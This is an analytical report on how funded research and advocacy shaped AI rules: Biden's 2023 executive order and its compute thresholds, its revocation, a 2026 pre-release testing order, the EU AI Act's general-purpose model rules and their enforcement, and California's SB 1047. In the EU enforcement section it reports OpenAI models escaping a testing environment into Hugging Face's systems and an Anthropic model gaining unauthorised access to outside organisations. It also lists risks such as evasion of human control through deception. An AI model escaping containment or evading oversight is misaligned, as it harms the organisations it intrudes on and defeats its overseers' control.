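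Also in July, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test new models before release and protect the weights. These voluntary commitments covered models more capable than those already on the market and contained no FLOP figure. At the same time, the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order.

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. His written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), used 10^26 operations as a possible threshold for a different duty, keeping models safe from theft. When he spoke, he referred to models several times larger than any existing system instead of giving the figure, according to the hearing record, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

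That description suggests that the 10^26 threshold is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, since anyone who wanted a round power of ten that exempted every existing model could have chosen it without reading RAND's testimony. The order's threshold for clusters is more distinctive, but it did not follow RAND's examples. Matheny's example of a large cluster had more than 1,000 AI chips, and Alstott's had more than 10,000. The order's threshold was 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 of the leading training chips of 2023, which could each perform roughly 10^15 operations per second.

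The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is better evidence of influence. Anderljung and colleagues list four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, spreading tailored disinformation, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order lists all but disinformation, in the same sequence, and its last item is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The wording is so similar that whoever wrote the definition had very probably read the paper, worked with one of its authors or used the same source. This is strong evidence that people in the funder's network influenced the wording, but much weaker evidence that the government would have required no reports without them.

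### Did the order capture RAND's six recommendations?

Alstott's testimony became the best-known point of comparison because Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used it against RAND. In a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in September, Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in the testimony. The table compares the six recommendations with section 4 of the order.

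| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters must report them, secure them and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters. Ordered proposals for reports and identity checks on foreign cloud customers only. Set no security standard for clusters | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Required developers above the same threshold to report what protection they had, but not to have any | Partial |
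| Independent assessors must check frontier models before, during and after training, and the government could hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their own test results. No independent assessment and no power to stop a release | Absent |
| Companies and agencies get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, with no safe harbour | Absent |
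| Sellers of DNA synthesis services and machines must check who their customers are | Encouraged customer screening, and tied federal research money to it | Partial |
| Sellers must screen synthetic DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Encouraged screening and ordered work on technical standards, but set no length | Partial |

None of the six recommendations fully matches the order. A generous reader could call the third a partial match, because the government would at least see some test results. Cruz's claim is roughly right if the order only has to deal with the same subject as a recommendation to capture it, but wrong if the order has to do what Alstott asked. The difference matters because the order contains none of Alstott's strongest proposals, which were compulsory security, outside assessment and the power to hold back a model.

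Matheny's June testimony fits the order better, at least on reporting. He asked for compulsory reports on clusters, training runs and models, giving 10^26 operations as an example, and section 4.2 of the order required such reports. An evaluator tracing the threshold should therefore start with Matheny, who had also asked for it three months earlier.

The gaps do not show that RAND had little influence, because Alstott was addressing senators, who can pass laws, while the White House had to work with powers it already held. The Defense Production Act gave the White House a basis for demanding information, but a licensing system for AI models would probably have needed Congress.

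### RAND's part in the drafting

Most of the public evidence on RAND's role comes from Politico's December 2023 reporting. According to Cruz's letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Politico found that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's job title) and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

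According to the letter, Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on potential risks from advanced AI. The section on reporting therefore literally counts as a funded idea.

Cruz writes as an opponent of the administration's AI policy. In his letter, he accuses the Biden administration of using AI rules to censor speech and calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In fact, most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. RAND had good reason to play down its role once the role became controversial. But Matheny acknowledged that role before the controversy, and even the spokesperson, who described a more modest role, conceded that RAND supplied recommendations. The dispute is over how much of the final text came from them.

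In process-tracing terms, written drafts are close to smoking-gun evidence that RAND influenced the wording. An evaluator could compare the drafts with the order to see which clauses came from RAND and which the White House changed. Even if the two matched exactly, officials might have asked RAND to write up a decision they had already made. Governments often use think tanks this way, and RAND runs four research centres for the federal government.

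The same problem affects Alstott's testimony, which came six weeks before the signing and about two months after the White House had said it was preparing an order. If he was already helping with section 4, his testimony may have repeated what he had sent to the White House. He may also have known what officials wanted and recommended it to the Senate. In either case, the testimony's resemblance to the order is poor evidence that it changed anything. Matheny's June statement passes this hoop test more easily because it came a month before the White House's announcement, although officials may have started work on the order before announcing it.

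There is little evidence from the officials' side. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, discussed the order at length in December 2024 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he presents the order as a more concrete version of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper from 2022, and does not mention RAND. We can infer little from this omission, because the interviewer did not ask who had drafted the order.

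### Would the White House have done it anyway?

RAND's leading figures on AI had recently worked in the White House. Matheny held senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022, and Alstott had served on the National Security Council and in the science office. They knew the people who would write an AI order and what such an order could contain. Officials might well have consulted them even without the $16 million, wherever they had gone next.

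Buchanan had joined the government in a similar way. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows, from records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that Matheny recruited him from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Matheny was the centre's founding director, and Open Philanthropy had given it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The documents cover his hiring, not the drafting of the order. Before he joined the government, he had already argued that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI.

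Because of these careers, the RAND grant deserves less credit and the funder may deserve more. Without the grant, the White House would still have had Buchanan, and Matheny and Alstott would still have had their contacts. Without any of Open Philanthropy's spending since 2019, Georgetown's centre might have been much smaller or might not have existed, and fewer people in Washington would have been thinking about training compute. An evaluator has to say which of these two scenarios is the counterfactual. The second gives the funder more credit, but it also makes the cost much larger because the Georgetown money has to be included. It is also harder to assess, since the centre's staff were well qualified and might have reached the government by other means. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

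Company support is another possible explanation, since it may have made the reporting duty much easier to adopt. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Matheny told the House that many AI firms were calling for government oversight. The largest developers had already agreed to testing and security measures in the voluntary commitments. Asking them to report their plans was a small further step, especially since the threshold exceeded the compute used to train any model they had built.

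Cruz took the firms' support as a sign that the order protected established companies from competition. Critics can also point to connections between the funder's network and Anthropic. Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee the company, Muehlhauser was on its board (unpaid and without shares), and Moskovitz had invested in it. These connections are a fair reason to examine the motives behind the policy, but the design of section 4.2 does not fit Cruz's accusation very well. A start-up would have had to train a model larger than any in existence before it had to report anything, so the requirement would have fallen first on the big developers.

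OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains much of the order's timing. Within a year, AI went from a specialist subject to one on which a president needed to be seen acting. At the hearing where Alstott testified, Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, said he was more terrified than hopeful about AI. Before Alstott spoke, Romney mentioned a suggestion he had already heard, that governments could control AI by tracking powerful chips. Buchanan points out that the Blueprint and the restrictions on selling chips to China both came before ChatGPT, so the administration was already interested in AI. All this makes it very likely that Biden would have signed some order on AI, but it does little to explain why the order contained a compute threshold.

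Some of the matches also have older sources. Section 4.2's rules for cloud companies extend Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to help identify foreign hackers who rent American computers. The DNA provisions refer to existing government guidance. RAND did not invent these ideas, though it may have helped to get them included in an order on AI.

How much credit remains depends on how the evaluator defines the outcome. The table below applies the formula from the previous section to three outcomes, using invented probabilities for each with and without RAND's AI work.

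| Outcome | Chance with the work (q1) | Chance without it (q0) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden signs some order on AI safety | 95% | 93% | 2% |
| The order makes developers report large training runs | 70% | 50% | 29% |
| The order does so with a threshold of 10^26 operations | 40% | 15% | 63% |

RAND's share of the credit is larger for narrower outcomes, but those outcomes also matter less. A threshold of 2 × 10^26 would have done almost the same job as 10^26, so even a large share of the credit for the exact number amounts to very little. The middle row is the one that matters for judging the grant, and the evidence there supports a moderate figure at best. RAND had direct access and supplied text, but officials with similar views were already in place, the companies did not object much, and several other groups were proposing the same thing. Multiplying the 63% by the benefit of the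 whole order would be a serious mistake.

### From signing to revocation

Buchanan said in December 2024 that the administration had completed "100 percent" of the order's deliverables on time. This is a respectable record, since the order gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. But a deliverable could be a report, a set of guidelines or a proposed rule, and finishing it on time does not mean that any AI model became safer.

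Few models were large enough to trigger the reporting duty. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. The drafters had chosen the threshold with future models in mind. Because companies also had to report planned training, the government could have learned something before any model exceeded the threshold. The reports were confidential, however, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything useful or acted on it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

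President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. The reporting duty could have applied for just under a year, since the Commerce Department had 90 days to introduce it. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to find and end the measures that had followed from Biden's order. Fortune (2025) quotes the administration's complaint that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI". This seems a poor fit for the threshold, which no known model had reached by summer 2024, though it may fit other parts of the order better.

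The revocation was foreseeable. The Republican platform had promised it, and a RAND paper from April 2024, quoted in Cruz's letter, warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Biden signed the order about a year before a close presidential election. An evaluator writing at the time could reasonably have given it about an even chance of surviving the next president's first months, and should have roughly halved the benefit expected after that point.

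New presidents keep some of their predecessors' orders. Biden kept Trump's order on foreign users of cloud computing and built part of section 4.2 on it, although Trump later cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day back in office. An order is more likely to last if the other party shares its purpose, as both parties shared the aim of countering foreign hackers. By 2024 the Republicans had made repealing Biden's AI order a campaign promise, and some people blame the order for turning the party against AI safety. Whether a funded policy lasts therefore depends partly on choices made during the advocacy, such as whether to seek a quick order from one president or a slower law with votes from both parties.

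Parts of the policy outlasted the order. Fortune reports that Trump told the White House to revise and reissue Biden's directives on how federal agencies buy and use AI, rather than drop them. The compute threshold also remained influential. By July 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10^26 FLOP had become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny in proposals for regulating frontier models. If legislators copied the threshold from the order, an evaluator should credit the order with some of what later laws achieve, even though it was revoked. But legislators may have taken the threshold directly from the researchers who had proposed it in 2023, in which case the order deserves less credit.

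### The return of testing in 2026

In December 2024, Buchanan knew that Trump planned to revoke the order, but he predicted "far more continuity than not continuity" in the substance of AI policy. For more than a year, this seemed too hopeful. In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a new executive order on AI and called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette".

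The plans went further than Biden's order in one important respect. Encode, an advocacy group, cites reports in the *New York Times* and Politico that the White House was considering government testing and approval of models before companies could release them. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said that future models which might create vulnerabilities should be released to the public only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". In 2023 Alstott had compared his proposal for independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The proposal was the third of his six recommendations, and Biden's order had left it out.

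The immediate cause seems to have been Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access in April 2026, citing a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (Epoch AI, June 2026) confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. The reports of a testing order emerged while the administration was meeting technology companies about Mythos and similar models. Trump's officials had opposed Biden's approach for more than a year, and within weeks of Mythos they were discussing something stricter. The slow effect of think-tank papers does not easily explain this timing.

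The order that followed in June 2026 provides for government review of advanced models before public release, so that developers can fix flaws first. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts this with Trump's earlier directives, which avoided such restrictions. A memorandum of 6 June also bans the use of advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of US citizens and lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly go against the administration's policy.

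Funders could still claim a smaller credit for this. When Mythos appeared, the government already had some experience with pre-release testing. The AI Safety Institute, a body within the federal standards agency, had been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements since Biden's time. Buchanan mentioned an OpenAI system that the institute had examined before its release in December 2024. Researchers had also spent years working out which dangers to test for. This fits Steven Teles's advice that advocates should have a bullet ready for the rare moment when it counts. To confirm the credit, an evaluator would need to know whether the 2026 order drew on the earlier work, or whether any government facing a model like Mythos would have thought of testing it.

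It is also unclear whether the new policy is what the funded researchers wanted. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, criticises the administration for suddenly restricting access to Anthropic's models on vague national security grounds, and suggests that the administration might override its own testing period. In February 2026 the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The Commerce Department then restricted Claude Fable 5, which raised the question of whether the earlier dispute had played a part. Officials can use the power to hold back dangerous models against a company they dislike. Alstott's short testimony in 2023 proposed holding back unsafe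 models but did not explain how to prevent such misuse.

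## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is harder to undo than an executive order. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states, and repealing it would take agreement from both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote. Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Its chapter on general-purpose AI models contains a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order.

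### Two tiers of duty

The lower tier applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market. Its duties appear in nearly their final form in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a text from 6 December 2023, two days before the negotiators struck their deal. A model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the regulator on request
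- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider that lets anyone download, use and modify its model is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the upper tier.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into the upper tier, for instance after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Researchers had recommended a means of updating the threshold, and the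 Act lets the Commission do so through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law.

Providers in the upper tier must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. The duty to protect the model is close to the mandatory security measures that Jeff Alstott of RAND had proposed and that Biden's order left out.

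The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces both tiers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict market access and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported these powers when they took effect.

### How the rules got into the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. A model that can write a poem, rank job applicants or help with a cyberattack doesn't fit this scheme, because its developer doesn't choose how it's used.

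The Council and Parliament then wrote their own versions. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces the changes up to November 2023. Members of Parliament were already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In late 2022, the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to settle the hard questions later.

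In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. In June Parliament instead adopted a separate article on "foundation models", a common name for large models that other companies build on. The article would have required the models' developers to account to regulators for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

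Negotiators from the three institutions then met in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on one text. By October they were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models". France, Germany and Italy resisted. France hoped for a European ChatGPT from Mistral, a start-up that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha. In November the three governments reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out.

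According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of rules, and initially no sanctions. Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted tiers with stricter rules for the most powerful models. The negotiators settled on something close to a Commission compromise between the two positions, and completed the deal on 8 December. The three countries still declined to endorse it before the winter holiday because they had not seen the final text, according to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*.

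The three governments got more of what they wanted than their public defeat suggests. The duties are binding, but a company can show that it meets them by following a code of practice. The Commission also couldn't fine model providers until August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. That delay looks a lot like "no sanctions in the first instance", though the EU phased in most of the Act and might have delayed the fines anyway.

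### What advocates and companies asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, was working on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, and its staff published a proposed legal definition in 2022. In a position paper for the trilogues, cited by Gstrein and colleagues, Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk asked lawmakers to treat foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI. The final Act drops the separate categories and uses only the term "general-purpose AI", so the institute got roughly what it wanted on definitions. But the Council had been using the same term since 2022, and negotiators choosing between two drafts could easily have picked it without outside help.

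The Future Society, another non-profit, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier as negotiators described it in October 2023. A study it published that December put the cost of complying at roughly 1% of a model's total development costs, which was useful for answering complaints from Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

Most of the Future of Life Institute's money came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021, so any credit for its work belongs to a different donor from the one behind GovAI. An evaluator would have to check The Future Society's grant records for those years before crediting any funder with its proposals.

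Companies had far more access to EU policymakers than civil society did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, up to October. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of them, and civil society for about one in ten. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of articles.

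Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta objected to disclosing copyrighted training material and to reporting environmental impact. In October 2023 Microsoft argued for regulating only the most capable models, while Google asked the negotiators to reject the special tier for those models.

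Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that this lobbying largely succeeded. It may have, but the group wrote before the December deal, which included binding duties that Google had opposed. The group's best-documented example is a Microsoft paper in favour of focusing on the most capable models. The paper is dated 13 October, four days before the tiered plan became public, and the group takes this as a sign that Microsoft had inside information. If so, the example supports a more modest claim, that Microsoft was adjusting its requests to a decision negotiators were already making, as Alstott may have done in Washington.

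ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for the chapter's existence. Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators and started a debate on whether such systems needed their own rules. Once a hundred million people were using it, the EU was unlikely to pass an AI law that ignored it. Advocates may still have had some influence, because lawmakers had debated the issue earlier in 2022 and already had drafts and definitions when public attention arrived. An evaluator should give advocates more credit for what the chapter contains than for the fact that it exists.

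### Where 10^25 came from

The compromise text of 6 December gives no reason for the threshold. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the figure a day later, from a leaked document. Neither document identifies who suggested the number, so an evaluator can't credit a think tank with it on this evidence. The text revised an earlier Commission proposal, so the Commission's staff are the obvious people to ask.

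The most likely explanation for the 10^25 FLOP threshold is that negotiators wanted a round number that GPT-4 would exceed. The draft defined the upper tier by comparison with the most advanced models. Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker wrote that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 FLOP (Hacker 2023, *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*). Anyone who started from the figure in Biden's order, then five weeks old, and wanted to include the best models already on sale would have lowered it by one power of ten.

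The idea of using compute at all more plausibly came from funded work. The papers and testimony by GovAI and RAND had made it familiar in the preceding months. The compromise text also has a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties, listing risks that these researchers had long worried about, including models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital attributes the list to "international approaches". By then these included the American order, which had drawn on people connected to GovAI, so the researchers' influence on the EU may have been partly indirect.

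### What the deal left out

The table compares what Parliament or the negotiators had proposed during 2023 with the compromise text of 6 December.

| Earlier proposal | Text of 6 December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of all foundation models account for foreseeable risks (Parliament, June) | Only providers of models with systemic risk assess and reduce risks | Narrowed |
| Cybersecurity rules for all foundation models (Parliament, June) | Only for models with systemic risk | Narrowed |
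| Independent auditors regularly check the most capable models (trilogue plan, October) | Providers evaluate their own models | Removed |
| Developers report environmental impact (under discussion in 2023) | Providers of models with systemic risk report energy use | Narrowed |
| Generative models come with a summary of copyrighted training data (Parliament, June) | All general-purpose models come with a summary of training content | Kept and widened |

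The EU's December 2023 rules would count as "adopted rules for frontier models", but they dropped outside checks on developers' work, which would have disappointed anyone who wanted the rules for that reason. This result matches Microsoft's request to remove independent experts, although France, Germany and Italy also wanted lighter rules and, unlike Microsoft, had votes in the Council.

The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the copyright disclosure stayed even though Google and Microsoft had asked for its removal. Narrowing the duties wasn't clearly a loss for funders such as Coefficient Giving that care mainly about catastrophic risks, because the upper tier covers the models they worry about most.

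Hacker thought the lower tier was "extremely toothless". He wanted adversarial testing to be compulsory for every foundation model, with outsiders helping to test the largest. He also wanted the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, which would have brought in GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard. In his view, models of that size already posed safety and security risks that self-regulation could not handle.

### The code of practice

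The Act requires providers, in broad terms, to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this into specific commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from companies, civil society and governments. As a vice-chair, GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped write the document that most affects what developers do in practice.

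The code restored some of what the deal had removed. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter commit to using independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one. The code is a better place than the threshold to look for the effect of funded expertise, because a few drafters made detailed choices that lawmakers had left open. But to assign credit to GovAI, someone would need to compare successive drafts and find out from the other drafters who had pushed for each clause.

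Industry lobbied over the code too. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's finding that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" from early in the process. When the final version appeared, Google and OpenAI were still reviewing it and Meta had signalled that it would refuse to sign, according to reports collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU code of practice presenting AI Act enforcement details unveiled*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI later signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

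Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to meet the Act's duties in some other way. *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, notes that only following formal European standards gives a company a legal presumption that it complies, so signing the code does not. The Commission has not yet requested any standards on general-purpose models.

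### The delay of 2026 and pressure on the threshold

In 2025 the European standards bodies missed April and August deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk AI systems, and without them companies didn't know exactly what to build. The EU responded with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to which the Council gave final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as machinery to August 2028.

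The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The duties had applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the omnibus clarified when the AI Office also supervises products that a company builds on its own model, and left areas such as policing and finance to national authorities. One Council draft during the negotiations would have limited the Office's powers, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

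The funded part of the Act, its rules for general-purpose models, survived, while the rules for high-risk uses, the Commission's original idea, were delayed by over a year. This was partly because the model rules depended less on the missing standards. Companies could follow the code of practice instead, which was ready, though about two months late.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, so opponents may not need to change the law. Before the duties began in August 2025, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP "in the near term". The paper argued that 10^25 would cover less capable models than the EU had intended. It also asked regulators not to count the computation that companies use to generate artificial training data, which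 would have let larger models stay below the existing threshold.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted the first problem in March 2024. In Clark (2024), *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he estimated that few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run but that many companies, including Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He expected the EU to end up regulating far more companies than it had planned.

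CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, worries instead that better training methods may quickly make the threshold a poor proxy for risk. These two criticisms call for opposite changes. The Commission should raise the threshold if the main problem is that too many harmless models exceed 10^25, but if the problem is that dangerous models can stay below it, the Commission should lower it or rely more on its power to designate models individually. A higher threshold would be a loss for safety advocates only if it exempted models worth checking.

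### Does the Act cost more than it protects?

European companies argued against the rules in a 2023 open letter with 150 signatories, warning of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a widening productivity gap with the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, thought Parliament's version would in effect prohibit European large language models. Besides paying lawyers, a company may have to release products later in Europe or move engineers from research to paperwork, and customers lose if a useful product never arrives.

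Hacker answered that someone has to make these systems safe, and that one developer can fix a flaw in the model more cheaply than a thousand customers can fix it in their products. He relied on The Future Society's 1% estimate, which covered models trained with 10^24 FLOP.

The estimate warrants some caution because it came from a group that favoured the rules, and it does not establish the cost of delays. It may also be too low for smaller developers. One per cent of a $10 million project is $100,000, which might pay for one specialist, but testing a model for dangerous abilities takes more than that. The 1% figure seems plausible for the largest developers, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and already test it.

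Cédric O's prediction has not come true so far. Mistral still develops large models, and it signed the code. But the final rules were milder than the ones he attacked, and we can't infer from Mistral's survival how many other European start-ups were never founded.

Nobody has measured how much the Act protects anyone. Most leading developers already tested their models and published safety policies before the duties applied, so they would do much of what they do under the Act even without it. The extra protection comes from making other developers do the same, and from preventing the leading ones from quietly dropping these practices when testing becomes inconvenient. Both effects depend on whether companies expect the AI Office to enforce the rules.

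### The first months of enforcement

The Office began with few people for the job, with 36 staff in its model evaluation unit in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It also faced a serious incident almost at once. OpenAI had just confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

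On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then but now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

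Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of training data. The duty to publish that summary had survived the lobbying of 2023 and had by then applied for a year, but many developers had given few details or none while the Commission could not fine them.

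In October the Office turned to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relays these details from Euronews, along with lawyers' objection that the Act's duties may not have applied, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing when they escaped.

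*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission requested more information in November on how many incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk writes the newsletter for the Future of Life Institute and co-wrote its 2023 position paper. The same issue covers an open letter in which The Future Society and others call for full enforcement, up to removing models from the market. They note that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Negotiators were considering independent audits for that purpose in October 2023.

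Some of the people who worked on the rules now advise the AI Office, which enforces them. Nicolas Moës, who has been executive director of The Future Society, is vice-chair of the scientific panel that can alert the Office to dangerous models. Funders could reasonably count this as a continuing benefit of their grants, though a small one until the panel's advice changes what the Office does.

By early December 2026, the known enforcement consisted of requests for information, the mildest of the available measures, which extend to fines and bans. Four months is too short to call this a failure, because large EU investigations usually take years and a developer may tighten its security as soon as a regulator asks about it.

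An evaluator could have allowed for this uncertainty from the start. Suppose that in early December 2023 she gave the rules a 90% chance of becoming law, a 70% chance of then reaching their enforcement date on time, and a 50% chance of changing what developers do after that. Multiplying these invented figures gives about a 32% chance that all three would happen. If she had treated the political deal as a finished success, she would have overstated the expected benefit by a factor of about three, before considering how much credit any grant deserved. The first two steps have now happened, which raises the figure to 50%. Whether the rules change what developers do now depends on the AI Office, and its first hard case may depend on whether the law applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

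## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed its veto

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and the most serious early attempt at binding rules for frontier models came from California. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that contain parts of it.

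### What the bill required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that much computing cost over $100 million. It also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million on computing to fine-tune such a model. Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by highly skilled attackers
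- be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a copy with only sensitive details removed.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other similarly serious harms counted too. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

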